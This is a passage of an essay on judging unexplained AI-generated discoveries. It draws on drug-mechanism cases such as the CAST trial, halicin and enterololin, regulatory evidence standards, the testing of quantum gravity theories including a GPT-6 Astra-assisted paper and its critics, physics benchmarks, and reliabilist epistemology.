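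Much of the disagreement depends on what counts as evidence of a mechanism. Phyllis Illari, who defends the thesis, distinguishes evidence that some mechanism exists from knowledge of its details. Williamson has since accepted that several well-run trials with a large effect can be enough to show that a mechanism exists, because they leave no other good explanation. In this weaker form the thesis is probably right, but it would not stop doctors from using the molecule. Chemicals often affect tumours, so people would have no reason to dismiss a good trial of the molecule the way they dismissed the prayer study. A stronger version that required knowing the details would rule out both the molecule and lithium.

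### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

The best-known case against relying on mechanisms comes from heart medicine. In the 1980s, doctors knew that heart attack survivors were more likely to die suddenly if their hearts produced many extra beats. Sudden deaths often result from a disturbed heart rhythm, and drugs such as encainide and flecainide suppressed the extra beats very well. The drugs seemed certain to save lives, so doctors prescribed them widely.

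The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested this assumption. Its researchers recruited heart attack survivors who had at least six extra beats an hour and few or no symptoms from them. They gave each patient a drug and kept only those whose extra beats fell by at least 80%. They then randomly assigned these patients to stay on the drug or switch to a placebo. Every patient in the comparison had therefore already responded to the drug as the theory required.

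The researchers stopped the encainide and flecainide part of the trial early. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%). This is about one extra death for every 21 patients treated. Disturbed heart rhythms, which the drugs were supposed to prevent, caused 43 of the deaths on the drugs and 16 of those on placebo. The trial continued with a third drug, moricizine, but in the first two weeks of treatment 17 of the 665 patients taking it died, compared with 3 of the 660 on placebo.

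Much of the original reasoning was correct. The drugs suppressed extra beats, and patients with more extra beats were more likely to die. But suppressing the beats did not prevent the deaths. The drugs also slow the electrical signals that make the heart contract. In scarred heart muscle, a slow signal can circle back and set off a new, sometimes fatal rhythm.

Jeremy Howick, a philosopher of medicine, uses cases like this to argue that reasoning from mechanisms is unreliable unless people know the mechanism almost completely. Russo and Williamson can reply that they ask for statistical evidence as well, and that doctors prescribed these drugs without it, so the trial counts more against trusting a mechanism alone than against their thesis. Knowing more of the mechanism later helped doctors decide who should take flecainide. They still prescribe it for some rhythm problems, but avoid it in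 people whose hearts are scarred.

If an AI system explained that the imagined molecule starves tumours by blocking a certain protein, doctors could make the same mistake. They might confirm that the molecule blocks the protein in every patient and still not know whether patients live longer.

### Finding the mechanism afterwards

A drug that nobody can explain when it is discovered may be explained later. In 2020 Jonathan Stokes and colleagues trained a neural network to recognise molecules that kill bacteria. *Use of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Discovery of Drugs* reports that the network picked out an existing compound that looked unlike ordinary antibiotics. The team named the compound halicin. Other researchers had studied it as a possible diabetes drug.

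The network's prediction did not explain how halicin kills bacteria, so the team studied how bacteria responded to it. Genes for movement became less active and genes for managing iron became more active, according to *The Delivery of the Novel Drug ‘Halicin’ Using Electrospun Fibers*. This suggested that halicin was disrupting the difference in acidity across the bacterial membrane, which bacteria use as a source of energy. Two tests were consistent with this idea, one using a dye that responds to the membrane's voltage and the other varying the acidity of the liquid around the bacteria.

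That explanation may be incomplete. *Safety and efficacy evaluation of halicin as an effective drug* reports that in bacteria later bred to resist halicin, the main mutations affected how they make proteins, transport substances and chemically alter nitro groups. Halicin contains a nitro group, so bacteria may have to alter that group before the drug can kill them. The same study found that rats clear halicin from their blood too quickly for it to treat infections throughout the body, a problem that knowing roughly how the drug works did not solve.

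AI helped to find the mechanism of the antibiotic enterololin, but not the drug itself. In *Discovery and artificial intelligence-guided mechanistic elucidation of a narrow-spectrum antibiotic*, Catacutan, Tran and colleagues found enterololin by testing 10,747 molecules on a strain of *E. coli* linked to Crohn's disease, an inflammation of the bowel. They then used DiffDock, an AI model that predicts how small molecules fit into proteins. Within minutes, it predicted that enterololin binds to LolCDE, a group of proteins that some bacteria need to move fatty proteins to their outer membrane.

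Stokes, who also led this work, told ContagionLive (2025) that the team could not assume the model was right, but could use its prediction to decide what to test next. They grew *E. coli* with enterololin until resistant bacteria appeared, and found that most of the mutations were in the genes for two of the predicted proteins. If changing a protein lets bacteria survive a drug, the drug probably acts through that protein. The team also measured which genes the drug switched on or off, and used the gene-editing tool CRISPR to make bacteria produce less of the suspected target. Both experiments pointed to the same transport system. MIT CSAIL's *AI maps how a new antibiotic targets gut bacteria* says that the work took about six months, whereas such studies often take 18 months to two years or more.

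The mechanism has already helped to explain which bacteria enterololin affects. Catacutan and colleagues described the drug as specific to one family of bacteria. Gartrell, Trigler and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging the lipoprotein trafficking pathway for the development of novel antimicrobials*, point out that it is also moderately active against a species from another family, which has the same transport proteins, when a helper drug lets it into the cell. They think its range depends on how similar the target is, whatever the bacteria's family. Biologists could therefore check a species' genes for the target to judge whether enterololin might kill it.

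Researchers could study the cancer molecule in much the same way, by exposing tumour cells to it until some become resistant and then looking for the mutations that protect them. This would work best if the molecule acts mainly on one protein. If it acts weakly on twenty, as many anaesthetics do, a single mutation might not protect the cells, and the molecule's mechanism could stay unclear for decades.

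### What regulators ask for

Since 1962, US law has required companies to provide "substantial evidence" that a new drug works. The law defines this as evidence from adequate and well-controlled investigations, including clinical ones, from which qualified experts could fairly conclude that the drug has its claimed effect. The FDA traditionally asked for at least two convincing trials. Since 1997 it has also been allowed to accept one trial plus confirmatory evidence, which can include laboratory evidence about the drug's mechanism.

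*Computational analyses of mechanism of action (MoA)* notes that companies do not have to know a drug's mechanism to get the drug approved, although they may be able to shorten or skip phase 2 if they understand it well. If they do not know the mechanism, they have to say so on the label. The imagined molecule could therefore be approved in the ordinary way, through two good trials. With only one trial, its makers would need other confirmatory evidence, such as results in animals.

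The FDA gives mechanisms a larger role when a treatment has too few patients for a randomised trial. In February 2025 doctors in Philadelphia treated a baby, KJ Muldoon, with a gene-editing therapy they had designed to correct his rare mutation. No trial could have compared two groups of patients with that mutation. That November, two senior FDA officials proposed a way to approve such treatments when their makers know the biological cause of the disease (Eglovitch, 2025, *FDA leaders propose new ‘plausible mechanism’ pathway for bespoke medicines*).

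The FDA published draft guidance in February 2026. PharmTech's *Impacts of FDA's Plausible Mechanism Framework for Ultra-Rare Disease Therapies* (2026) explains that developers would have to identify the abnormality that causes the disease, aim the treatment at it and show that the treatment reached or edited its target. They would also compare treated patients against good records of how the disease progresses without treatment. McDermott's *FDA proposes new evidence playbook for individualized therapies* points out that the usual legal standard still applies and that the FDA says this is not a new pathway, although people often call it one.

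The FDA's plausible mechanism guidance was still a draft in July 2026 (Life Science Leader, *Understanding FDA's Plausible Mechanism Framework For Genetic Medicines*, 2026). On 27 October the FDA added a second draft, on individualised gene editing. It covers cases in which developers test several versions of a treatment under one application (RAPS, *FDA issues draft guidance on individualized gene editing products*). The versions are for different groups of patients with the same disease (Jensen, *FDA unveils guidance for ‘plug and play’ gene therapies*, 2026).

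This approach has a stronger basis than the heart drugs did, although they also hit their target in every patient. Doctors knew only that extra heartbeats were associated with death, whereas a developer using the FDA's framework has to know that the mutation causes the disease. Correcting the mutation is therefore much more likely to help, though the treatment could still do harm in some other way.

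The cancer molecule would not qualify under this framework because nobody could say which abnormality it corrects. There would also be enough patients for a randomised trial, so the FDA would have little reason to accept weaker evidence.

In a separate draft on AI from January 2025, the FDA proposed that companies show how far an AI model's output can be trusted for a particular purpose. A company would first state the question and the model's role in answering it. It would then judge the risk from how much the decision depends on the model and how serious a mistake would be. The higher the risk, the more thoroughly it would have to test the model. The draft does not cover using AI to discover drugs, so it would not require a company to explain how its system found a molecule.

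The European Medicines Agency (EMA), the FDA's counterpart in the European Union, does discuss drug discovery in a reflection paper from September 2024. It considers the risk of using AI at this stage low, because if an AI system proposes a poor molecule, the harm usually falls mainly on the developer. The agency prefers models that people can interpret, but accepts opaque ones if developers can show that transparent models do not perform well enough. In January 2026, the two agencies jointly published ten non-binding principles for using AI in drug development.

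The EMA's reasoning makes sense for molecules that fail in trials. It is less reassuring for a molecule that passes its trials and harms patients 20 years later. Under the FDA's draft, using an AI simulation to rule out such harm would be high-risk, because the claim would depend almost entirely on the model and a mistake could injure millions of healthy people.

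## Testing a unified theory of physics

The imagined equations for quantum gravity would be harder to test than the cancer molecule. Patients who take the molecule get better or worse within months, but the equations would differ from existing theories mainly in conditions that nobody can create or visit.

Physics rests on quantum theory and general relativity. General relativity, which Albert Einstein completed in 1915, describes gravity as the curving of space and time by matter and energy. Both theories work extremely well, but they conflict when something is both very small and very heavy, such as the centre of a black hole. A theory of quantum gravity would cover those cases, and a fully unified theory would also account for all known particles and forces.

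### What a candidate theory has to pass

Physicists can do some tests by calculation alone. Quantum theory gives the probabilities of all the possible outcomes of an experiment, and if they added up to 1.2, physicists could reject the theory without doing the experiment. The answers also have to be finite. When physicists treat gravity the way they treat other forces, they get infinite answers for collisions between gravitons, the hypothetical particles of gravity. They can cancel an infinity by adding a constant to the theory and measuring its value. Electromagnetism needs only a few of these constants, but gravity needs infinitely many, so physicists could make the theory fit almost any result at high energies.

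A candidate also has to agree with general relativity and quantum theory wherever experiments have confirmed them, which is demanding. Quantum theory correctly predicts the strength of the electron's magnetism to about one part in a trillion. In 2017, light and gravitational waves from a collision of two stars reached Earth within two seconds of each other after travelling for 130 million years. This rules out any theory in which gravitational waves travel even a millionth slower than light.

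Einstein's theory of general relativity passed this kind of test against Isaac Newton's theory, which it replaced. When gravity is weak and objects move slowly, Einstein's equations reduce to Newton's. Their predictions for Mercury's orbit differ by only 43 arcseconds a century, about 1/84 of a degree. Astronomers had already noticed that the orbit differed from Newton's prediction by this amount and could not explain why.

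The most convincing test is a new prediction that comes true. General relativity predicted that starlight passing the edge of the Sun would bend by 1.75 arcseconds, twice the deflection calculated from Newton's theory. British astronomers photographed stars close to the Sun during an eclipse in 1919 and found a deflection near the value general relativity predicted.

### When several theories fit the same data

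Physicists need new predictions because more than one theory can agree with everything they already know. Suppose three measurements give the points (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2). The formula y = x fits all three. So does

y = x + c·x(x − 1)(x − 2)

for any value of c, because the extra part is zero at all three points. At x = 3 the simple formula gives 3, but the other gives 3 + 6c, which could be any number. Philosophers call this problem underdetermination, meaning that the data do not determine which theory is right.

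A fourth measurement would rule out nearly all of these formulas. But some theories predict the same result for every possible measurement. Hendrik Lorentz explained the behaviour of light with a medium, the ether, that makes moving objects shrink and moving clocks run slow. The final version of his theory makes the same predictions as Einstein's special relativity. Physicists chose Einstein's because it did not need a medium that nobody could detect.

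Physicists have usually struggled to find even one theory that fits. The philosopher Kyle Stanford argues that scientists have repeatedly failed to think of the theories that later replaced their own. A highly capable AI system might instead produce thousands of sets of equations that all agree with existing measurements. Physicists would then need a way to choose between them.

### How much a correct prediction should count

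Bayes' theorem shows how much a piece of evidence should change a belief:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (chance of the evidence if the theory is true ÷ chance of the evidence if it is false)

Suppose physicists think the imagined equations have a 1% chance of being right, which is odds of 1 to 99. The equations predict the value of something nobody has measured. If they are right, the measurement will certainly agree, and if they are wrong, it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of agreeing by luck. If the measurement agrees, the odds become 1,000 to 99, so the physicists should now think the equations have about a 91% chance of being right.

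Suppose instead that the equations match a thousand measurements the AI system already had. This is weak evidence, despite the number of measurements, because the system would have discarded any equations that did not match. False equations would therefore fit the data too, and belief should stay near 1%. Even if half of all false proposals would have failed to fit, belief should rise to only about 2%.

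A theory can gain support from data that were already known, provided nobody adjusted the theory to fit them. Mercury's orbit was strong evidence for general relativity in 1915 because Einstein's equations gave the unexplained 43 arcseconds per century in the advance of its perihelion, and they had no constant he could tune to get that figure. If an AI system had learned from most of the world's physics papers, it would be hard to tell whether its equations had been adjusted to fit known data.

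The jump to 91% also assumes that no other plausible theory makes the same prediction. Suppose physicists give the equations a 1% chance of being correct and give rival theories that make the same prediction a combined chance of 4%. A successful measurement then raises the equations' chance to only about 20%, because it supports the rivals just as strongly.

The number of theories the system proposed also matters. If it produced 1,000 theories with different predictions, one of them would probably match the measurement by luck. If there was a 1% chance that one of the thousand was right, each began with a 0.001% chance. Matching the measurement raises a theory's chance to about 1%, a thousandfold increase, but the theory is still very probably wrong. Physicists would therefore need to know about the failed theories as well as the successful one. They could also ask for a second prediction,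 which would probably be wrong if the first had matched only by luck.

### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

A system can also make excellent predictions without containing anything like the right theory. Keyon Vafa, Peter Chang, Ashesh Rambachan and Sendhil Mullainathan tested this in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) by training a neural network on the paths of planets in millions of simulated solar systems. The network learned to predict very accurately where each planet would go next.

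Newton's law of gravity explains these paths. It says that the force between two bodies is

F = Gm₁m₂/r²

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. To find out whether the network had learned something equivalent, the researchers trained it further on a small number of examples of the forces themselves. If it had already learned Newton's law in some form, a few examples should have been enough. But its predictions of the forces were poor. The researchers then used software to search for a formula that described those predictions. The formula it found was nonsense as physics, and it found a different one for each sample of solar systems.

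The network had apparently learned shortcuts that worked for the task it was trained on. Johannes Kepler's description of orbits as ellipses had a similar limit. Astronomers could use it to predict where Mars would be, but it did not apply to tides or falling apples, which Newton's law of gravity also covers.

The experiment shows that accurate predictions of one kind are weak evidence that predictions of another kind will be accurate. That is a serious limitation for quantum gravity, because physicists would most want to use the equations where they have no measurements. The experiment does not show that AI systems cannot discover physical laws, since the network was small and nobody had asked it for a law. Later language models have learned Newton's law from books and can apply it.

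### Why direct tests are out of reach

Quantum effects on gravity should become strong near the Planck energy, which comes from combining the constants of quantum theory, relativity and gravity:

E = √(ħc⁵/G) ≈ 10¹⁹ GeV

A gigaelectronvolt (GeV) is roughly the energy contained in the mass of one proton. The Large Hadron Collider near Geneva, the most powerful particle accelerator, collides protons at about 10⁴ GeV. The Planck energy is 10¹⁵ times higher. If the magnets stay the same, the energy a ring-shaped collider can reach grows in proportion to its size. The present ring is 27 kilometres around, so one that reached the Planck energy would be nearly 3,000 light years around.

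More precise measurements at lower energies would not help much either. In the usual approximation, quantum corrections to gravity are about as large as the square of the ratio of the collision energy to the Planck energy. At the Large Hadron Collider that is (10⁻¹⁵)², or one part in 10³⁰, while the most precise measurements of a particle's properties reach about one part in 10¹³.

Some theories predict effects that build up over long distances, which astronomers can test. For example, some physicists suggested that very energetic light might travel slightly slower than other light because of the quantum structure of space. In 2009, NASA's Fermi telescope detected a burst of gamma rays that had been travelling for more than seven billion years. The simplest version of the idea implied that the burst's most energetic particle of light would arrive about a second late. It arrived less than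 a second after the burst began, which ruled that version out.

Physicists also hope to test in the laboratory whether gravity is quantum at all. They would place two tiny objects close together and see whether gravity alone can entangle them. Entanglement would count heavily against theories in which gravity is classical. However, it would not help physicists choose between theories of quantum gravity, since nearly all of them predict it.

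### Can a theory earn support without experiments?

The philosopher Richard Dawid argued in *String Theory and the Scientific Method* (2013) that physicists can have good reasons to trust a theory before they can test it. His main example was string theory, which replaces particles with tiny vibrating strings. He gave three reasons to trust it. Physicists had searched hard for alternatives and found none as good. The theory also explained things it was not designed to explain. Earlier theories that physicists had supported for similar reasons, such as the Standard Model of particle physics, later passed their tests.

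Dawid, Stephan Hartmann and Jan Sprenger later used Bayes' theorem to support the argument about alternatives. Suppose physicists have found one satisfactory theory, and it is equally likely to be the only one or one of ten. Its chance of being right is 55%, the average of 100% if it is the only one and 10% if there are ten. Suppose also that if there were ten, physicists would have had only a 20% chance of not finding another by now. Their failure to find another therefore makes it more likely that there is only one, and the theory's chance of being right rises to 85%.

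The weak point is the 20% figure, which physicists have no reliable way of estimating. If the other theories were too difficult for anyone to find, the failed search would not be evidence either way, and the chance would stay at 55%. Physicists may also have failed to find other theories because most of them were working on the same one.

George Ellis and Joe Silk objected in *Nature* in 2014 that physics would lose its credibility if physicists stopped requiring experimental tests. Carlo Rovelli, who works on a rival to string theory called loop quantum gravity, has pointed to supersymmetry as a warning. Many physicists expected the Large Hadron Collider to find the new particles that supersymmetry predicts, largely because the idea was elegant and solved several problems at once, but the collider has not found them. Dawid replies that he never meant such arguments to replace experiments,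 and that physicists already rely on them when they decide which theories to spend their careers on.

Dawid is probably right that these arguments can justify working on a theory, but they are a poor basis for believing one and would be even weaker for unexplained equations from an AI system. Physicists could not judge how thoroughly the system had searched for alternatives unless they could follow the search. They would also struggle to tell whether the equations explained something unexpected if they did not know what the system had been aiming for.

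### The paper written with GPT-6 Astra

Physicists have only mathematical tests for assessing the quantum gravity paper posted on 25 November 2026. In *An algebraic quantization of gravity from the null cone*, the physicist Venkatesa Chandrasekaran (2026) proposes a way to turn general relativity into a quantum theory without first choosing a fixed background of space and time. He is the only author, but says he developed several of the calculations and proofs with GPT-6 Astra over many months. The work used about 400 million tokens, the small chunks of text that language models process. He does not say which steps came from the model. Faisal (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra Helped Write a Quantum Gravity Theory*, reports that Chandrasekaran works on OpenAI's reasoning team as well as at Stanford.

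The theory starts with a causal diamond, the region of space and time between one event and a later one. Light rays spreading out from the first event and light rays converging on the second form its boundary. The two sets of rays meet at a surface that Chandrasekaran calls the corner.

The equations of general relativity include constraints that link conditions at neighbouring points, so not every imaginable arrangement of space and time is allowed. These constraints are easier to solve along light rays, so Chandrasekaran solves them there first. This leaves quantities that can vary freely, including the two ways in which gravitational waves can stretch space. He then applies the rules of quantum theory to those quantities. To describe a larger region, he joins diamonds by adding up the contributions of every possible state on their shared boundary.

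Chandrasekaran claims that this gives a finite answer in one calculation, where a pair of gravitons appears and disappears and the usual approximation gives infinity. Other claimed results are that a diamond of limited size has only a finite number of independent quantum states, and that at low energies the theory reproduces Einstein's equations, along with the first quantum correction to them.

He also derives a famous formula for the entropy of a black hole, which measures how many microscopic arrangements it could have. Jacob Bekenstein and Stephen Hawking found in the 1970s that this entropy is proportional to the area of the black hole's surface:

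S = A/(4Għ)

in units where the speed of light is 1. For large black holes that do not rotate, Chandrasekaran obtains a small correction to the formula, and it agrees with one that Ashoke Sen had calculated by a different method in 2012.

The agreement with Sen is a meaningful check, because his calculation depends only on low-energy physics and any correct theory of quantum gravity should reproduce it. Sen noted that the existing result from loop quantum gravity did not seem to. But Chandrasekaran knew the answer he had to reach, so the match is less impressive than a successful prediction. Sen's figure is itself calculated, since nobody has measured the entropy of a black hole.

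Even if every claim in the paper is correct, the theory it presents is not a unified one. Antipov (2026), in *GPT-6 против Claude*, points out that the theory describes gravity without matter, and that Chandrasekaran has not yet derived a prediction that experiments could test to distinguish it from its rivals. For now, physicists can only check whether the theory is consistent and whether it really reduces to general relativity.

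### Oppenheim's review

Oppenheim published a critical review a day after the paper appeared. He considers the whole approach, canonical quantisation, unpromising. Physicists who use it take a classical theory and replace its quantities with quantum operators. Unlike ordinary numbers, operators can give different results when multiplied in a different order. A single classical theory can therefore lead to several quantum theories, none of which is guaranteed to reproduce the original at large scales. The first version of this programme stalled in the 1980s.

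Oppenheim asked a group of Claude agents to list the known obstacles to canonical quantisation and check how the paper dealt with each. The agents listed 21. By their count, the paper solves one minor obstacle, sidesteps seven, gets past six by assumption and does not mention the other seven.

This tally is a rough guide at best, because the obstacles are not equally important and a paper can reasonably sidestep a problem if its method avoids the conditions that cause it. For example, Oppenheim thinks Chandrasekaran's classical solution of the constraints looks sound. He says he did not check every detail of the agents' work, but knows the subject well enough to be confident that the paper has not established its claims.

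He puts more weight on three tests that any theory of quantum gravity should pass:

- **Black hole entropy.** The theory should give the right entropy by counting a black hole's microscopic states, as string theorists did in 1996 for certain idealised black holes. Oppenheim says that Chandrasekaran uses an older, indirect argument instead. That argument needs the number of states in a region to be finite, and Oppenheim thinks the proof of this assumes its own conclusion.
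- **Diffeomorphism invariance.** In general relativity, the physics does not depend on how people label points in space and time. A quantum theory of gravity should keep this property. According to Oppenheim, the paper takes it as an axiom without showing that any theory satisfies all its axioms.
- **The classical limit.** The theory should reduce to general relativity at large scales. Oppenheim objects that the argument for this relies on an operator, the Hamiltonian, that the paper never constructs.

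Oppenheim has a competing theory in which gravity stays classical and only matter is quantum. That gives him a reason to be sceptical of attempts to quantise gravity, but it also means he knows where they tend to fail. Oppenheim (2026) says in *Postquantum gravity* that frank assessments of this kind are rare, because the people who know a theory's problems best usually work on it and can lose funding if they speak openly.

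Other physicists have also been cautious. *Quantum Gravity Solved?* (2026), a post on the physics blog atdotde, concluded that important issues remained before anyone could claim success. The blogger had skimmed the paper and then discussed it with Claude, saying that nobody has time to read papers any more.

### Mogni's comment

*Comment on "An algebraic quantization of gravity from the null cone"* (Mogni, 2026), a more technical criticism, followed on 29 November. It examines the claim that a diamond of limited size has a finite number of states. Chandrasekaran measures the size of a diamond with a "clock" that records how far light has to travel to reach the corner. Along one ray, the reading is roughly the radius of the corner multiplied by the average of e^Ξ, where Ξ is zero when no gravitational waves disturb the light and positive otherwise.

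Because e^Ξ is never less than 1, the radius cannot be much larger than the clock's reading. A limit on the reading therefore limits the corner's area and restricts the gravitational waves inside the diamond. Chandrasekaran argues that only a finite number of states can satisfy both restrictions.

Mogni's first objection is that there may be no such states. The uncertainty principle prevents gravitational waves from being exactly zero everywhere, so Ξ always has a minimum value. Mogni calculates this minimum in a simplified version of the theory by dividing a light ray into shorter and shorter stretches. Each time their length halves, the lower bound on Ξ roughly quadruples. The smallest possible clock reading therefore grows without limit, and no state fits inside the diamond, however large the diamond is.

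Physicists often deal with such a problem by subtracting the fluctuations of empty space. But Ξ could then be negative, and a limit on the clock would no longer automatically limit the area. Mogni proves that, for a simplified clock of this type, infinitely many states would fit in the diamond. In these simplified cases the diamond therefore holds either no states or infinitely many, while the paper's argument requires a finite number greater than zero. Mogni leaves open whether the full theory avoids the problem.

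Mogni also questions how Chandrasekaran gets from a limited area to a finite number of states. This step compares a whole diamond with one that has been cut and glued back together, and it uses a sum that is finite only if the number of states is already finite. The argument therefore needs an independent reason to think the sum converges. This is close to Oppenheim's complaint that the proof assumes what it sets out to show.

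### What Chandrasekaran concedes

The current version of Chandrasekaran's paper, which came out after Mogni's comment, ends with a section on open questions. The section covers several points raised by the two critics, though the paper's acknowledgements name neither. Chandrasekaran still argues that a diamond has a finite number of states, but he accepts that a fully rigorous proof about the clock "remains to be done". His argument relies partly on an estimate of how often gravitational waves would focus light strongly in the classical theory. The estimate does not answer Mogni's objection, which is about what happens to the quantum clock at ever finer scales.

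He also leaves open whether different orderings of the operators would lead to different predictions. Oppenheim had complained that the paper did not check whether solving the constraints before applying quantum theory gives the same answer as solving them afterwards. Chandrasekaran shows that the two methods agree in one simple case, but does not know whether they agree in general.

The section also proposes a better test, in which physicists would use the full theory to calculate the probability that two gravitons collide and fly off at right angles. Chandrasekaran calls this an important test and leaves it to future work. A finite and sensible answer would be real progress, because the usual approach breaks down for graviton collisions.

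On present evidence, the paper has not established a theory of quantum gravity, and its central claim about finite states has a serious gap. It is still easier to assess than the imagined equations would be, because Chandrasekaran explains his reasoning in 83 pages that other specialists can follow. Mogni identified a particular doubtful step within four days. Critics of unexplained equations could examine only the equations and their consequences.

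### What physics benchmarks measure

Two sets of test problems give a better idea of which parts of such work AI systems can do reliably. The first, *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026), contains 50 unpublished problems from specialists in different areas of theoretical physics. A world expert could typically solve one in a day or less. GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50, at an average cost of less than $3 per problem. It solved 46 without internet access.

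In one problem, the AI system has to calculate when a certain kind of black hole starts to give back the information that fell into it. A published paper solves a similar problem in five dimensions. The system has to adapt the paper's method to four dimensions and solve the resulting equations numerically, taking care at points where they break down. A physicist who co-wrote the paper needed about a day for this.

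GPT-6 Astra's score was originally lower. *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (Kagan-Kans, 2026) reports that the model at first seemed to have solved nearly 90% of the problems. The researchers gave it the experts' solutions and asked where it had gone wrong, and its response placed the mistakes in the experts' solutions. The experts checked and agreed. Andreas Karch, who had written one of the faulty solutions, now uses the model to look for errors in his old papers, and says it produces comments on nearly all of them.

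The researchers could settle these disagreements because each problem had a definite answer that experts could work out again. They had reason to recheck an answer only when the model and the expert disagreed, so they would have been less likely to notice a mistake that both had made. They also ran each test only once, and some experts had used AI to help solve their own problems.

The second benchmark, *FrontierPhysics* (Bingran You, Ke and colleagues, 2026), covers much more of the research process. Its 56 tasks are based on physicists' own projects, which took them about 270 days each on average. An AI system receives a short description of the project, like one a senior researcher might give a new colleague. It has up to ten hours to read the literature, choose a method, do the work and write a paper. It passes only if its numerical results are correct and its paper meets every essential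 requirement set by the physicist who contributed the task. Another AI system grades the paper.

Each model made 168 attempts, three at each task. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, passing 46 (27%). GPT-6 Astra passed 23% at its highest setting. Strict marking of the papers only partly explains the low scores, since Claude Opus 5.5 got all the numerical results right in just 46% of its attempts.

The physicists also read 168 attempts by GPT-6 Astra at a slightly lower setting. Nine had failed only because of grading errors, so this benchmark also somewhat understated the model's ability. The most common problem was a lack of rigour, which affected 48% of the failures. Sometimes the model checked its work with a method that relied on the same wrong assumption, so the check could not reveal the mistake. In 34% of the failures, the model lacked an expert's intuition, for example about which source of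 error mattered most in an experiment. It rarely lacked knowledge of physics or made a calculation mistake.

The two results are compatible because the benchmarks test different abilities. In TheoPhysEval, a person has already chosen a question that has a clear answer and that known methods can solve, whereas in FrontierPhysics the AI system has to make most of those choices itself. Chandra and colleagues similarly divide physics research into building a theory, deciding what questions to ask of it and turning those questions into calculations, and say that their problems test only the last stage. In their experience, AI systems are still poor at judging which problems are interesting and at switching to an easier problem when they get stuck.

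An AI system like GPT-6 Astra could therefore be very useful to physicists who had received the imagined equations. It could work out what the equations imply for a black hole or a collision of gravitons, probably with fewer mistakes than most experts would make. But both benchmarks had known answers to check against, and nobody knows the correct answer for the inside of a black hole.

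## Trusting a system because of its track record

When people cannot check an answer themselves, they often consider how reliable its source has been. Most people trust a thermometer without knowing how it works, because thermometers usually show the right temperature. People might trust an AI system with a long record of correct results in the same way, even when it produces a molecule or a set of equations that nobody can explain.

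### Reliability as a reason to believe

In 1979, the philosopher Alvin Goldman defended a general version of this idea called process reliabilism, which holds that a belief is justified if the process that produced it usually produces true beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) lists eyesight, memory and good reasoning as reliable processes, and wishful thinking and guesswork as unreliable. A reliable process can sometimes be wrong. The believer also does not have to know how it works, so people were justified in believing what they saw long before anyone understood the retina.

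Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, applied this idea to computer simulations and called their view "computational reliabilism". They accept that nobody can follow every step of a large simulation. But they argue that researchers can still be justified in believing its results if they have evidence from outside the calculation that the simulation is reliable.

Some of this evidence comes from testing. Researchers can verify that the program solves the equations it is meant to solve, and validate its results against measurements. They can also check whether different models agree. For example, two very different simulations of a flu-like epidemic in Italy agreed closely on when cases would peak, though one had 5 to 10% more people infected. Durán and Formanek also treat the past successes and failures of the methods used as evidence, along with expert judgement, though they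 consider expert judgement weak evidence on its own.

They ask for reasons to think that these checks work, which simple process reliabilism does not require. In 1980 the philosopher Laurence BonJour showed why such reasons might matter by imagining a man called Norman, who has perfectly reliable clairvoyance but no evidence that he has it. One day, Norman's clairvoyance leads him to believe that the president is in New York. The belief comes from a reliable process, but most people would say that Norman has no right to it. A new AI system could likewise give excellent answers that nobody yet has reason to trust.

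Computational reliabilism does not require transparency, the ability to see how a system reached its answer. Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, argues that transparency would not be enough to justify an answer. His example is a neural network that two computer scientists trained in 2016 on about 1,850 ID photos to distinguish people who were wanted or convicted of crimes from people who were not. Given one photo from each group, it would rate the wanted or convicted person as more likely to be a criminal about 95% of the time. Durán says that knowing which facial features the network used would not justify calling anyone a criminal, because criminality depends on laws and social conditions.

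This example is a good argument against relying on accuracy alone, but a weaker argument against transparency. Carl Bergstrom and Jevin West, who study misleading uses of data, suggested that the network had mostly learned to detect smiles, which were more common in the photos of people without convictions. If so, looking inside the network could have exposed the mistake.

Alvarado (2024), in *Challenges for Computational Reliabilism*, similarly argues that an account of a device's reliability must include its internal features. Mercury freezes at about −39°C, so anyone who knows that a thermometer contains mercury can tell that it will fail in colder weather, however good its record. Someone who knows only its record would have to test it in such cold to find out.

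Durán also looks for evidence that a system fits established science and has survived scrutiny by other researchers. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) suggests that another sign of reliability is whether people and the system do better together than either does alone. These signs are less useful for a breakthrough that departs from established science and that experts cannot follow. People would then have to rely mainly on tests and past results.

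### Trusting an expert

Patients trust surgeons in much the same way, since few could check a surgeon's reasoning. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asks how a layperson can choose between two experts who disagree. He considers their arguments, whether other experts agree, their credentials, signs of bias and their track records, and thinks that track records may be the best evidence.

Goldman argues that non-experts can judge an expert's record when the expert's claims become easy to check later, as many do. In 2000, only someone with special knowledge could say whether there would be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day can check by looking up. People who see an astronomer predict many eclipses correctly can infer, without following the calculations, that the astronomer has special knowledge. The claims about the molecule would also become checkable, but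 those about the inside of a black hole may never be, because anyone who went in to look could not report back.

Some of the other kinds of evidence Goldman discusses are harder to use with AI. Quick, fluent answers can be a sign that an expert has mastered a subject, though he warns that a well-coached witness can give the same impression. Language models write fluently whether or not they are right. Agreement can also mislead, because a follower who would repeat a guru's opinion whether it was true or false adds no evidence by agreeing.

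A company that reports its own AI system's successes has an interest in the result, which may bias its reports. This kind of bias is a familiar problem in drug research. Goldman cites a 1999 analysis of published cancer drug studies, in which 38% of studies funded by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies.

People also know roughly which human abilities go together. A surgeon who can transplant a liver, for example, can almost certainly stitch a cut. The abilities of AI systems are more uneven, so success at a hard task is weaker evidence of success at an easier one. Durán has also surveyed a debate about whether trust involves an "extra factor" beyond reliance, such as counting on someone's goodwill. Even if people can never trust an AI system in that fuller sense, reliance is enough for deciding whether its molecule is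 likely to work.

### Chess, weather and proteins

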